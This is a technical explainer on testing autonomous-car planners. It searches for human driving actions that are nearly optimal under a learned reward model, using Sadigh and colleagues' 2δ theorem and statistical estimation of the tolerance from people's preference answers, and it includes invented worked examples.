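# Testing a learned reward model by searching for human actions that expose its errors

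## What a learned reward model of a person is, and why it needs testing

A learned reward model of a person is a function that scores how much a person would want a course of action. It is fitted to what people do or say they prefer. Engineers build such models so that a machine can predict people, because if the function is accurate, the person will mostly do what scores highest. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars, though a similar function, fitted to people's choices between written answers, is also used to train language models. The fit is never exact, and a machine that plans on the model's predictions can fail when the person does something else. One way to test the model is to search for human actions that would be the best choice under a slightly different reward function, and to check whether any of them makes the machine fail.

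*Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars* (Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia, 2019) proposed this test and illustrated it with a lane change. A white autonomous car has to merge into the lane of an orange car driven by a person. The white car's software contains a learned reward model of that driver. The model predicts that she will look after her own safety and follow trajectory A, which leaves room to merge, so the white car starts to merge. This is a good plan for the modeled driver, but the real driver acts on a slightly different reward function. She takes trajectory B, a small variation on A, and the cars collide.

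### From features to a reward

The model scores each moment of driving with a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the scene that a driver should care about:

r_H = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w₅φ₅

Sadigh and colleagues use five features: the distance to the edges of the road, the distance to the middle of the lane, the car's heading, its speed, and the distance to other vehicles. Sadigh's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which contains the first version of the method, gives the formulas. The two road features have the bell-shaped form c₁·exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance, so they are strongest close up and fade quickly. The speed feature is the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, and the heading feature measures how well the car lines up with the road. The feature for distance to other vehicles is a bell-shaped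 bump around the autonomous car, longer along its direction of travel than across it.

The designers fix the features in advance, and only the weights w vary from one driver to another. A driver with a heavy penalty on the collision feature keeps farther from other cars than a driver with a light penalty and a strong preference for speed. Summing r_H over the N time steps of a planning period gives R_H, the learned reward of a whole trajectory, which consists of the states and actions of both cars over that period.

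The weights are learned from recorded driving by a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. The inverse problem, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out in 2000, starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Too many reward functions meet this condition, and some are useless as explanations. If every weight is zero, for instance, all behaviour is equally good, so the recorded behaviour counts as optimal.

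Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by giving every possible path a probability. Many probability distributions match the recorded behaviour on the average value of each feature. They chose the one with maximum entropy, which builds in no preferences beyond that match. Sadigh's work applies the same form to cars, making the probability of a sequence of human actions u_H, given the starting situation x and the autonomous car's actions u_R, proportional to the exponential of that sequence's reward.

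P(u_H | x, w) ∝ exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H))

Fitting then means finding the weights that make the recorded driving most probable. All-zero weights are no longer a solution, because they make every sequence equally probable, while real drivers choose some sequences far more often than others.

A person who follows this rule is noisily rational, meaning she usually does something close to the best thing. If one sequence has a reward higher by 1 than another, it is about 2.7 times as probable. If the difference is 0.1, it is only about 1.1 times as probable, which is close to a coin toss. Small differences in learned reward are therefore weak evidence of which of two actions a person will take, even when the model is exactly right.

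The rule predicts people better than some obvious alternatives. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most likely route shared on average 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72% for a model that always picked the fastest road. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) still makes high-reward driving exponentially more likely, but replaces the hand-built features with a reward from a discriminator, a classifier trained to separate real driving from the model's imitation of it.

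### What the car does with the model

The planner in the lane-change example runs two optimisations, one inside the other. For each plan u_R, it computes the human actions u_H that would maximise R_H in response. It then picks the plan that, combined with the human's response, scores highest on the car's own reward function R_R, which covers goals such as reaching the other lane and avoiding collisions. The car carries out only the first step of the plan, then repeats the calculation from its new position.

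Sadigh's dissertation explains this arrangement. In principle, the car and the driver are playing a game in which neither knows exactly what the other wants. Solving that game is far too slow for a moving car, and people don't compute game-theoretic equilibria when they drive. So the model assumes that the driver foresees the car's plan over a short horizon, treats it as fixed, and responds as well as she can. Sadigh concedes that this model of a person would fail in adversarial situations but expects it to suffice for everyday ones.

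A learned reward model lets the car count on people reacting to it. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes cars that merge in front of a driver so that she slows down, or back up slightly at an intersection so that she goes first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. In a poster by Sadigh and colleagues on the same planner, a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind her, while a car that predicts her braking merges ahead.

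The danger is that the car merges ahead only because the model predicts that she will brake. In the dissertation's user study, ten people drove a simulator alongside the planner. The car shifted their behaviour in the intended direction, but they did not match the model's ideal response. The planner also prepares only for the single most probable response, instead of using the noisy rule that produced the weights. It therefore does not account for a driver who does the second-best thing, even when the exponential rule makes that almost as likely as the best.

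Sadigh and colleagues note that the test works for any source of the car's actions, including a neural network, and for any way of learning the reward.

### Where the learned reward goes wrong

No choice of weights can express something that the features leave out. The fullest evidence comes from *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021), which rebuilt the driver model from Sadigh's planner with minor changes and fitted it to drone recordings of German motorways. The study had to exclude every lane change to the right, because German drivers must keep right when the lane is free and none of the features captures that rule. Features that describe a driver's effect on others seem to matter too. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020),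 removing them made the model less accurate.

Siebinga and colleagues ended up with 5,581 leftward lane changes, and the fitting procedure failed on 2,302 of them. They put each of the 3,279 fitted models back into the situation it was fitted to, with perfect knowledge of where the surrounding cars would go. Every human driver in the set had changed lanes safely.

| What the fitted model did | Share of 3,279 cases |
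|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the person had | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

Many of the model's collisions occurred because the recorded driver, though careful, changed lanes into the zone that the collision feature penalizes. The shape of that zone was fixed, so the model could fit the lane change only with a very low weight on avoiding other cars. With that weight, the model stayed in its lane and ran into the vehicle ahead.

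These figures don't measure how often Sadigh's planner would fail. Siebinga and colleagues fitted each model to a single lane change, and the planning period was only a fifth of a second, because they kept the earlier work's five time steps and the video ran at 25 frames per second. They did not connect the model to a controller, so nobody knows how many of these errors would have caused an accident. They doubt that more data would help much, though, because they attribute the errors to the features.

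A reward model can also be wrong because it was learned from too little data. The weights in Sadigh's dissertation came from one person driving in a simulator among autonomous cars that followed precomputed routes. Data like this contains few emergencies and reflects only one driver's temperament. Even a model fitted to many drivers may be wrong about a particular driver who is more aggressive or less attentive than average.

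A learned reward model can also be wrong because of its assumptions about how people choose. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with a wrong model of the person, give the example of someone who walks to a café and finds it closed. A method that assumes people have full knowledge will infer that this person wanted a walk. The essay also simulates a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task, while a model that allowed for procrastination never assigned that a high probability. In driving, the same kind of error would be to infer that a driver is indifferent to the merging car when she failed to brake because she had not seen it.

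Learned reward models can also overestimate how cautious people are. *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compared methods on real merging traffic and found that assuming all drivers reason the same way pushed the learned weights towards safety and comfort. Overestimating caution is probably the worse error for a car deciding whether to merge, because the model will predict room that other drivers do not leave.

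Ordinary accuracy checks often miss such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person simply enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. Siebinga and colleagues similarly point out that a predicted path can be very close to the real one on average and still pass through the side of another car. Averages are a poor way to find out whether a model's errors fall where they cause harm, which is what matters.

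### Looking for one failure, or proving there is none

Engineers who want assurance about a system can attempt verification or falsification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property the system must satisfy, such as keeping a minimum distance from every object. The procedure answers "yes" if the property holds for every behaviour the environment model allows, and otherwise "no", usually with a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

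Falsification is the smaller task of finding one input that makes the system fail. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021), for example, trains a program to adjust a traffic scenario over repeated simulations until the vehicle violates its specification. One failure proves that the system can fail, but an unsuccessful search is much less conclusive because it may have missed a failing input.

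When the environment includes a person, both tasks depend on which human behaviours the environment model allows. If it allows anything a driver could physically do, a driver who deliberately swerves into the white car can make almost any lane change fail, and the analysis raises alarms that don't help the designer. Seshia and colleagues warn that broad environment models produce too many such spurious reports. If the environment model allows only the best action under the learned reward, the lane change passes, but only for a driver who acts exactly as the learned reward predicts.

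In 2016, Seshia and colleagues called for an intermediate approach that would explicitly include uncertainty about a learned model of a person in the analysis. Sadigh's dissertation supplied a method the following year, and the 2019 paper presents it with the same theorem and the same two driving scenarios. The method performs falsification, although the paper's title uses the word "verifying". It searches for the human actions that are worst for the car, among those that would be optimal under some reward function close to the learned one. Sadigh ends the dissertation's chapter on the method by saying that falsification is not enough for designing safe controllers, and the chapters after it cover building controllers from formal specifications.

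The definition of "close" determines what the search can find. Sadigh and colleagues set the limit with a tolerance δ, and proved that the actions it admits are those whose learned reward is less than 2δ below the best. If δ is zero, the test only repeats the car's own prediction. They acknowledge that the search will nearly always find some failure when δ is large enough, so they also use the method to find the value of δ at which failures begin.

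## The search problem and its tolerance condition

The test starts once the robot car has chosen its plan, u_R*. The search keeps that plan and the starting situation x fixed and varies only u_H, the person's actions over the planning period. Each u_H gives a value for the learned reward R_H and for the robot's own reward R_R. In the driving examples of Sadigh and colleagues, a negative R_R means a collision, so a search for crashes looks for human actions that make R_R negative.

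The person acts on a true reward R†, which nobody knows. Sadigh and colleagues assume that the learned reward is always less than δ away from it:

|R_H(x, u_R, u_H) − R†(x, u_R, u_H)| < δ for every x, u_R and u_H

They assume nothing else about R†. It need not be a weighted sum of features, and it may depend on something the designers forgot. The search problem is then:

minimise R_R(x, u_R*, u_H) over u_H,
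subject to: some R† within δ of R_H makes u_H the person's best action.

The minimisation looks for the worst thing the person could do to the car. The constraint rules out a driver who swerves into the car for no reason, because her reward would be far from the learned one. The search scores the car's plan as if the car carried it out to the end. A real car replans after every step and might get out of the way, so an action that causes a crash in the search would not always cause one on the road.

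### Why "some R†" makes the problem hard

To check the constraint for one particular u_H, the search has to find a reward function within δ of R_H that makes u_H the best choice. A reward function assigns a number to every trajectory, and continuous steering and acceleration allow infinitely many trajectories, so the search would have to look through functions that each have infinitely many values. Testing each function also takes a lot of computation, because confirming that u_H is best under it requires another optimisation that compares u_H with everything else the driver could do. The search would have to repeat all of this for every u_H it considered.

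*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) points out that any observed behaviour is optimal under infinitely many reward functions, so the hard part is finding out whether one of them is close enough to R_H.

*Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys problems of this kind, which start from a decision and look for an objective that would make it optimal. The usual version is to find the smallest change to an estimated objective that makes the decision optimal. For the lane change, this is the smallest change to R_H that makes u_H the driver's best action. If that change is less than δ, the search may use u_H. Chan and colleagues note that a constraint of this kind produces a bilevel program, an optimisation with another optimisation inside its constraints, and much of their survey covers ways of reducing such programs to a single level.

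### The 2δ theorem

Sadigh and colleagues found a reduction that removes R† altogether. Since x and u_R* are fixed, the learned reward of an action u can be shortened to R_H(u). Let u* be the best action under the learned reward, and let R_H* be its reward. The theorem is that some R† within δ of R_H makes u the best action exactly when

R_H(u) > R_H* − 2δ.

The reward gap of an action u is R_H* − R_H(u), and the condition requires this gap to be below 2δ. Equivalently, R_H(u) must exceed R_H* − 2δ. The computer calculates this threshold once, before the search begins, and can then check any action by evaluating R_H at that action.

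The proof has to work in both directions. Suppose first that u is the best action under some R† within δ of R_H. Three facts follow:

1. R_H(u) > R†(u) − δ, because the two rewards differ by less than δ at u.
2. R†(u) ≥ R†(u*), because u is the best action under R†.
3. R†(u*) > R_H* − δ, because the two rewards differ by less than δ at u*.

Putting these together gives R_H(u) > R†(u) − δ ≥ R†(u*) − δ > R_H* − 2δ, which is the condition.

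Now suppose instead that u satisfies the condition. Sadigh and colleagues construct an R† that makes u the best action by adding δ to the learned reward of u and subtracting δ from the learned reward of every other action. The new reward of u is R_H(u) + δ, which is more than R_H* − δ. Every other action had a learned reward of at most R_H*, so its new reward is at most R_H* − δ, and u is the best action under R†.

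The theorem is correct as stated, but this construction has a small flaw, which also appears in the proof in Sadigh's dissertation. R† lies exactly δ away from R_H, while the tolerance requires less than δ. Shifting by a slightly smaller amount s, larger than half the reward gap of u but smaller than δ, fixes this. Such an s always exists because the condition requires the gap to be below 2δ. The reward of u becomes R_H(u) + s, and every other action gets at most R_H* − s. Since 2s is larger than the gap, u still has the highest reward. For other starting situations and other plans, R† can equal R_H.

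The factor is 2 because a choice compares two actions and the model can be wrong about both. It may underrate u by almost δ and overrate u* by almost δ, which makes the comparison wrong by almost 2δ. If the model were known to be exactly right about u*, the limit would be δ.

The same factor appears outside driving research. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) contains a lemma about decision problems with no end point, where a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If the best action in every state beats the others by ι in total reward, then changing the reward of each step by less than ι(1 − γ)/2 cannot change the best policy. The bound includes 1 − γ because errors at single steps add up over time, and it is divided by 2 because the errors can lower the best action's total while raising another's.

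### What the tolerance measures

The tolerance applies to a whole trajectory, so small errors at each step can use it up. If the learned reward is off by 0.02 at every step, the total error can reach 0.1 over five steps and 0.2 over ten.

The size of the tolerance δ also depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying every learned reward by ten leaves the driver's best action unchanged but makes every reward gap ten times larger, so δ must also be ten times larger to allow the same actions. A tolerance of 0.1 therefore means little without the scale. Sadigh's method of fitting the weights does set a scale, because the noisily rational rule ties differences in reward to ratios of probability.

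The theorem also holds under a weaker assumption about R†, which Sadigh and colleagues mention in a remark. For any two trajectories A and B, the learned difference R_H(A) − R_H(B) only has to be within 2δ of the true difference R†(A) − R†(B). Suppose δ is 0.1 and a driver's true reward is 5 higher than the learned reward on every trajectory. The original assumption excludes her because the model is wrong by 5 everywhere. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the difference between any two, so she makes exactly the choices the model predicts, and the weaker assumption includes her. The weaker assumption is also easier to check, because Sadigh and colleagues estimate δ from people's choices between two options, which reveal only which one they prefer.

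### A worked example with four actions

In this invented lane change, the driver of the orange car has only four options. The white car's plan is already fixed, and the model has given each option one score for the driver and one for the white car.

| Driver's action | Learned reward | Reward gap | Allowed when δ is above | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
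| Brake | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.9 |
| Drift towards the white car | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| Speed up | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.6 (collision) |

The white car predicts that the driver will keep her speed. With δ at 0.05, the search can use any action with a reward gap below 0.10, which here means keeping speed or braking. Braking helps the white car, so the worst outcome the search can find is the one the car already predicted, where the robot's reward is 0.8.

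With δ at 0.10, the limit on the gap rises to 0.20 and the search can choose drifting. This lowers the robot's reward to 0.1, which is a close call but not a crash. With δ at 0.15, the limit is 0.30, which still excludes speeding up because its gap is exactly 0.30 and must be below the limit. At any larger δ, speeding up is allowed and the search returns a counterexample, so the plan's failure threshold is 0.15.

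The construction in the proof shows which driver would cause the crash. With δ at 0.16, each reward can be shifted by 0.155. The reward for speeding up rises from 0.70 to 0.855, while the rewards for keeping speed, braking and drifting fall to 0.845, 0.795 and 0.695. A driver with these rewards speeds up, and the learned reward is wrong about each of her options by 0.155, which is less than δ.

A designer who forgot the factor of 2 and allowed only actions with a gap below δ would set the threshold at 0.30 and think the plan is twice as robust as it is.

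The example also shows that a model can make quite large errors without causing harm. Braking could have a gap of 0.01 or 0.5 and the failure threshold would be the same, because a driver who brakes never hurts the white car. The threshold depends on how far the dangerous action falls below the best one.

### A wrong reward or a careless driver

The condition R_H(u) > R_H* − 2δ also describes a driver whose reward is exactly the learned one but who sometimes chooses a slightly suboptimal action. The theorem therefore makes her equivalent, in the search, to a driver who acts optimally under a slightly different reward, so a counterexample could come from either.

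Lazzati and colleagues hold recorded behaviour fixed and use the same quantity to score candidate reward functions, based on how close the behaviour comes to the best possible performance under each one. They define the set of reward functions under which a person falls short of the best performance by no more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 2δ, then R_H is in the set for an action u whenever u satisfies the tolerance condition.

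A real driver may well have a reward that differs from the learned one and also be careless. Suppose her true reward is within δ of the learned one, and her actions fall short of her own best by at most ε. The three steps of the proof still hold with ε subtracted along the way, so the reward gap of her action must be below 2δ + ε. A tolerance that accounts only for errors in the reward is therefore too small for drivers who also choose badly. In the lane change above, the plan passes when δ is 0.10. If the driver may also fall short by 0.15, the limit becomes 0.35, and speeding up is allowed.

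Some mistakes are too large for a small tolerance to cover. For example, a driver who has not seen the white car may do something she would rate as terrible if she knew it was there. The learned reward accounts for the white car, so it gives that action a very large gap, and the search excludes it unless δ is large enough to admit many other actions too.

### Reward functions that no driver has

The R† in the proof is a strange function because, compared with R_H, it raises the reward of one sequence of actions and lowers the reward of all the others, including those that differ from it by a tiny turn of the wheel. A driver with this reward would insist on one exact path and be noticeably less happy with a path a centimetre to the left.

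The spike does not invalidate the theorem, which only requires that some R† exist. But it affects what the test finds, because the search may use any action with a gap below 2δ, including many that become optimal only under a reward as odd as this one.

Limiting how quickly the error, R† − R_H, may change from one action to the next narrows the range of actions the search can use. Requiring R† to be smooth would not, because a smooth function can also have an extremely narrow peak. Suppose that the driver controls one number, the steering u, and that the learned reward R_H is 1 − u², so that she prefers to go straight. With δ at 0.02, the search can use any u between −0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that the error never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of steering. R† has a slope of zero at the driver's best action, so the slope of the error there must cancel the slope of R_H, which is −2u. This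 is possible only for u between −0.05 and 0.05, a quarter of the original range.

But the designer has to know that such a limit holds for real drivers, and it may not. Many of the things a reward model can miss change a driver's preferences abruptly. For example, a driver may be content close to a solid lane marking but strongly averse to crossing it. If the features ignore lane markings, the error jumps at the line, and a limit on how steeply the error can change would exclude this ordinary driver.

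### Allowing only rewards built from the same features

A stricter approach requires R† to use the same features as R_H, with different weights. The driver may care more about speed or less about other cars, but she cares only about the features on the designers' list.

This rules out some actions completely. For example, three actions might each get two scores from 0 to 1, one for the driver's speed and one for how much space she keeps.

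| Action | Speed | Space | Learned reward with weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Action C has a reward gap of 0.1, so the 2δ condition allows it once δ exceeds 0.05. But no reweighting with nonnegative weights makes C the best choice. With weights w₁ and w₂, C scores 0.4(w₁ + w₂). The larger weight is at least half the sum, so either A or B scores at least 0.5(w₁ + w₂). If both weights are zero, all three actions tie.

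C is a reasonable choice because it gives more space than A and more speed than B. Researchers who study how to optimise several goals at once call options like C unsupported. *ParetoChat* (2026) gives the geometric reason that a weighted sum misses them. The winners of a weighted sum lie on the boundary of the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains all the options. When the weights are positive, the winners lie on the part of the boundary that faces towards more speed and more space, which here is the straight line from A to B. That line passes through (0.5, 0.5), which is better than C on both counts, so C lies below the line and cannot win. In *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, Bachtler (2026) states equivalently that no weights make an unsupported option win.

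This result depends on the ban on negative weights. With weights of −1 and −1, C wins easily, but those weights describe a driver who dislikes both speed and space. Fitting can also lead toward weights with the wrong sign. In 97% of the cases where Siebinga and colleagues could not fit their driver model, the procedure seemed to be moving toward a weight that rewarded the driver for departing from her preferred speed. They suggest that restricting the signs of the weights might have made the fits succeed.

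A person could reasonably choose C because she likes a balance between speed and space. Suppose her true reward is the learned reward plus 0.3 times the smaller of the two features. Then A and B still score 0.5, and C scores 0.52. The learned reward is 0.12 too low for C and correct for A and B. Subtracting 0.06 from all three true rewards leaves her choices unchanged and makes every error 0.06 in size, so a tolerance of 0.07 covers her. A search limited to reweighted features would not include her true reward at any tolerance.

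Real drivers also do things that no reweighting explains. Siebinga and colleagues describe a driver who moves into a slow, crowded left lane to overtake a truck ahead in the right lane. The benefit comes after the model's planning period ends, and until then the collision feature penalizes her for being near other cars. They found that no weights on their features would produce this manoeuvre. A planning period longer than their fifth of a second might account for some similar cases, but it would not supply a missing feature.

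### What the restriction gains and costs

Limiting R† to the given features gives each counterexample an explanation that a designer can judge, such as a driver who gives collisions two thirds of the expected weight. The same weights apply in every situation, so the designer can also check whether anyone with those weights would have driven as the people in the recordings did. A spike is built for one starting point and one plan, so the R† behind a crash in a lane change doesn't predict what the same driver does at an intersection.

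Shared features also make some other tests much easier. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies the related problem of checking whether whatever is optimal under a robot's reward function is also optimal under a person's. If both rewards are weighted sums of the same features, an efficient and exact test exists. The tester can run it by reading the robot's weights, or even by asking the robot which of two trajectories it prefers.

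However, the simple inequality no longer works. Half the reward gap is the smallest error that makes an action optimal when R† can take any value at any action. When R† has to be a weighted sum, the necessary error can be larger, and for an action like C no error is enough. The computer must again search for weights and check the chosen action against every rival. Chan and colleagues describe a manageable case, in which the person's own problem is a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Finding the smallest change to the objective that makes her decision optimal can then also be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This holds when the size of the change is measured as the sum of the absolute changes to the coefficients, or as the largest of them.

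The driving problem does not have this form, because the features are bell-shaped curves and squared differences of the car's position and speed. A designer could still list a few thousand candidate trajectories and compute the features of each. Requiring one of them to beat all the others then gives a set of linear inequalities in the weights, as does requiring the new reward to stay within δ of R_H on every listed trajectory. The answer holds only for the listed trajectories, so it could be wrong if the designer left out a better option for the driver.

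For the same δ, the functions that Sadigh and colleagues allow include every reweighted reward within the tolerance, so their set of human actions contains the restricted set. If no action with a gap below 2δ causes a crash, then no driver with reweighted features and the same tolerance causes one either. The reverse does not hold, and a crash found with the 2δ condition may depend on a driver who could not exist.

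The larger set seems the better place to start. Siebinga and colleagues traced their model's collisions to its features, not its weights, and a search over weights alone cannot find such errors. Searching the larger set produces a number of false alarms, but designers can deal with those afterwards, by checking whether reasonable weights would explain a counterexample, or during the search, by limiting how improbable or unnatural the driver's actions may be. They have no comparable way to recover a crash that the search excluded.

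## Choosing the tolerance from people's answers and behaviour

The tolerance δ limits the difference between the learned reward, which a computer can evaluate, and the true reward, which nobody can observe. But a person choosing between two options compares their true rewards, so her choices give some information about that difference. Sadigh and colleagues estimate δ by showing a person two trajectories and asking which she prefers. Recorded driving gives another estimate, because a driver's actions are also choices.

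### What one answer reveals

Call the two trajectories A and B, and let e_A be the model's error on A, the true reward minus the learned one. If the person prefers A, then A has the higher true reward:

R_H(A) + e_A > R_H(B) + e_B

Moving the errors to one side gives

e_A − e_B > R_H(B) − R_H(A).

The left side, χ, is the difference between two model errors. The computer can calculate the right side, D, before asking the question. An answer of "A" therefore means χ > D, and "B" means χ < D.

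Suppose the learned reward is 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so D is −0.3. If the person prefers A, as the model predicts, we learn only that χ is above −0.3, which would also be true of a perfect model. If she prefers B, χ is below −0.3, so the model misjudges the difference between the two trajectories by more than 0.3.

Sadigh and colleagues define the error with the opposite sign from the one used here, but then use it with the same sign. This inconsistency doesn't affect the tolerance, because it only changes χ to −χ and the tolerance depends on the size of χ.

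An answer shows only whether χ is above or below D. Statisticians call such observations current status data. According to *Confidence intervals for the current status model* (2016), they are common in reliability studies where testing destroys the object. For example, an engineer who cuts open a pipe after ten years learns whether it has corroded but not when the corrosion began.

### From many answers to a distribution

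Sadigh and colleagues assume that χ comes from the same unknown distribution for every question. They sort the M questions so that D₁ < D₂ < … < D_M, and write p_i for the probability that χ is below D_i. The probability of getting exactly the observed answers is then a product, with a factor p_i for every "B" and a factor 1 − p_i for every "A". The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of values that makes this product largest, subject to

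0 ≤ p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_M ≤ 1.

The probabilities must rise in this way because whenever χ is below a small D it is also below a larger one.

Without that constraint, every p_i would be 0 or 1, whichever matched the answer. The constraint matters when a "B" comes before an "A" in the sorted list, since the probabilities cannot rise to 1 and then fall to 0. Neighbouring questions then have to share a value q. If a run of questions contains a answers of "A" and b of "B", its log-likelihood is a·log(1 − q) + b·log q. Setting the derivative to zero gives b/q = a/(1 − q), so q = b/(a + b), the share of "B" answers in the run.

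A drawing shows which questions belong together. It starts at the origin and goes through the sorted answers, moving one step to the right for every "A" and one step up for every "B". This makes a staircase that tends to get steeper, because "B" becomes more likely as D rises. A string stretched tightly under the staircase from start to end follows the lower edge of its convex hull. Each straight piece of the string covers one run of questions, and q for that run is the piece's height divided by the sum of its height and width.

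The string gives the best grouping because any other grouping can be improved. If a run's straight line passes above a corner of the staircase, the questions before that corner have a smaller share of "B" answers than the questions after it. Lowering q slightly for the earlier questions and raising it for the later ones then makes the observed answers more probable and keeps the probabilities in order.

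Sorting takes time proportional to M log M, and drawing the staircase and finding the string take time proportional to M. For a few hundred answers, this is negligible compared with the time people spend answering.

Groeneboom and Wellner had already described the estimator in 1992, using an equivalent diagram, according to *Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010). *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring* (2025) notes that fitting by least squares gives the same result. This history is useful because statisticians have worked out how accurate the estimate is.

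### Six answers

In this invented case, a person answers six questions.

| Learned difference D | Answer | Estimated probability that χ < D |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | A | 0 |
| −0.2 | A | 0 |
| −0.1 | B | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | A | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | B | 1 |
| 0.4 | B | 1 |

The staircase goes right twice, up, right, and up twice. The string runs flat for two steps, then diagonally under the two middle answers, then straight up. On this estimate χ always lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so 2δ is 0.2 and δ is 0.1.

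The estimate also implies that χ never lies between −0.1 and 0.1, because the probability is 0.5 at both ends of that interval. The model would then misjudge every comparison by at least 0.1. Six answers are too few to support either this conclusion or the estimate that χ never goes beyond 0.2 in either direction. Suppose that χ is below −0.4 in 10% of comparisons and below −0.2 in 25%, with the same percentages above 0.4 and 0.2. The model then misjudges half of all comparisons by more than 0.2, yet the four outer questions would still get the answers in the table with probability 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.9, or about 46%.

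The method causes this overconfidence because its estimated probability is always 0 until the first "B" and always 1 after the last "A", however few questions lie beyond those points. If the person had agreed with the model on all six questions, the method would have put χ between −0.1 and 0.1 and δ at 0.05, only because no question involved a difference smaller than 0.1.

The 2010 paper shows that the estimator's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes eight times as many answers, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. The error shrinks faster if the distribution is assumed to be smooth. The 2016 paper builds confidence intervals from a smoothed version of the estimator by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimate on many resampled copies of the data. Sadigh and colleagues report no such intervals, but they suggest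 fitting a Gaussian, which takes fewer answers to estimate. The estimated probability of very large errors then depends mainly on the assumed bell-curve shape, because few answers provide direct evidence about such errors.

### From the distribution to a tolerance

The 2δ theorem needs only a bound on the size of χ, the model's error in the difference in reward between two trajectories. If a driver prefers some action to the predicted one, u*, the model can score that action below u* by at most its error on that pair.

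Sadigh and colleagues therefore take 2δ directly from the distribution of χ, choosing it so that

P(|χ| > 2δ) < ε,

where ε is the tolerated error and 1 − ε is the confidence level.

They also show how to recover the distribution of a single error from that of χ, using moment generating functions, but point out that the search does not need it. Using it would give a larger tolerance, because it would allow for two errors reaching opposite extremes together, which rarely happens. If single errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, 95% of them lie within 1.96σ of zero, which makes 2δ equal to 3.92σ. The difference of two such errors has a standard deviation of only 1.41σ, so 95% of the values of χ lie within 2.77σ of zero.

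The estimated δ is meaningful only on the scale of the learned reward, which the noisily rational rule fixes. On that scale, an action with a reward gap of 0.2 is e^(−0.2), or 0.82, times as probable as the best action. A search with δ at 0.1 is thus limited to a narrow range of actions, those at least 82% as probable under the model as the best action.

### The study with 100 answers

Sadigh and colleagues asked 100 such questions, drew the staircase, and estimated the distribution of χ both from the string and with a Gaussian. They then chose δ = 0.1 for a "confidence level of ε = 0.74". Sadigh's dissertation has the same wording. Both texts had just defined ε as the tolerated error, so 0.74 could be either the confidence level or the tolerated error.

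| | If 0.74 is the confidence level | If 0.74 is the tolerated error |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons the model may misjudge by more than 0.2 | 26% | 74% |
| How often the person may contradict the model when it scores two trajectories 0.2 apart | 13% | 37% |
| δ for 95% confidence, if χ is Gaussian with mean zero | 0.17 | 0.59 |

The figures in the second row are half those in the first because an error of that size contradicts the model only if it favours the trajectory the model ranks lower.

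The phrase "confidence level" suggests that 74% is the confidence, and a tolerance that fails three times out of four would be an odd choice. Even on this favourable reading, 74% is low for a safety test, and a 95% level would raise δ to about 0.17, above the 0.11 at which the lane change starts to fail.

A hundred answers may be too few to distinguish the two readings. Only questions with a learned difference near 0.2 are very informative about how often χ exceeds 0.2, and the paper does not report how the trajectory pairs were chosen. If 20 of the 100 questions were of this kind and the person contradicted the model on three, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of contradiction would run from about 3% to 38%. The model's error would then exceed 0.2 on between 6% and 76% of comparisons.

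### What the method takes for granted

The query method assumes that people answer consistently. Sadigh's dissertation says that people are "not noisy" and always respond with a particular preference. But the learned reward comes from a fit that assumes people are noisily rational. If they are, a person whose reward is exactly the learned one will pick the worse of two trajectories 45% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.2. The query method counts every such answer as a model error and, given enough answers, would set δ at about 1.8 for a perfect model at 95% confidence. Both readings of the 100-answer study imply a contradiction rate below 45%, so either the person was more consistent than the noisily rational model predicts or the reward in the study had a different scale.

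The tolerance should include some of the noise in people's answers, because drivers are also careless and the search treats a careless action like a slightly different reward. But people may be careless in different ways when comparing two animations than when driving. Asking some questions twice would help identify this noise, since a fixed reward cannot explain a reversed answer.

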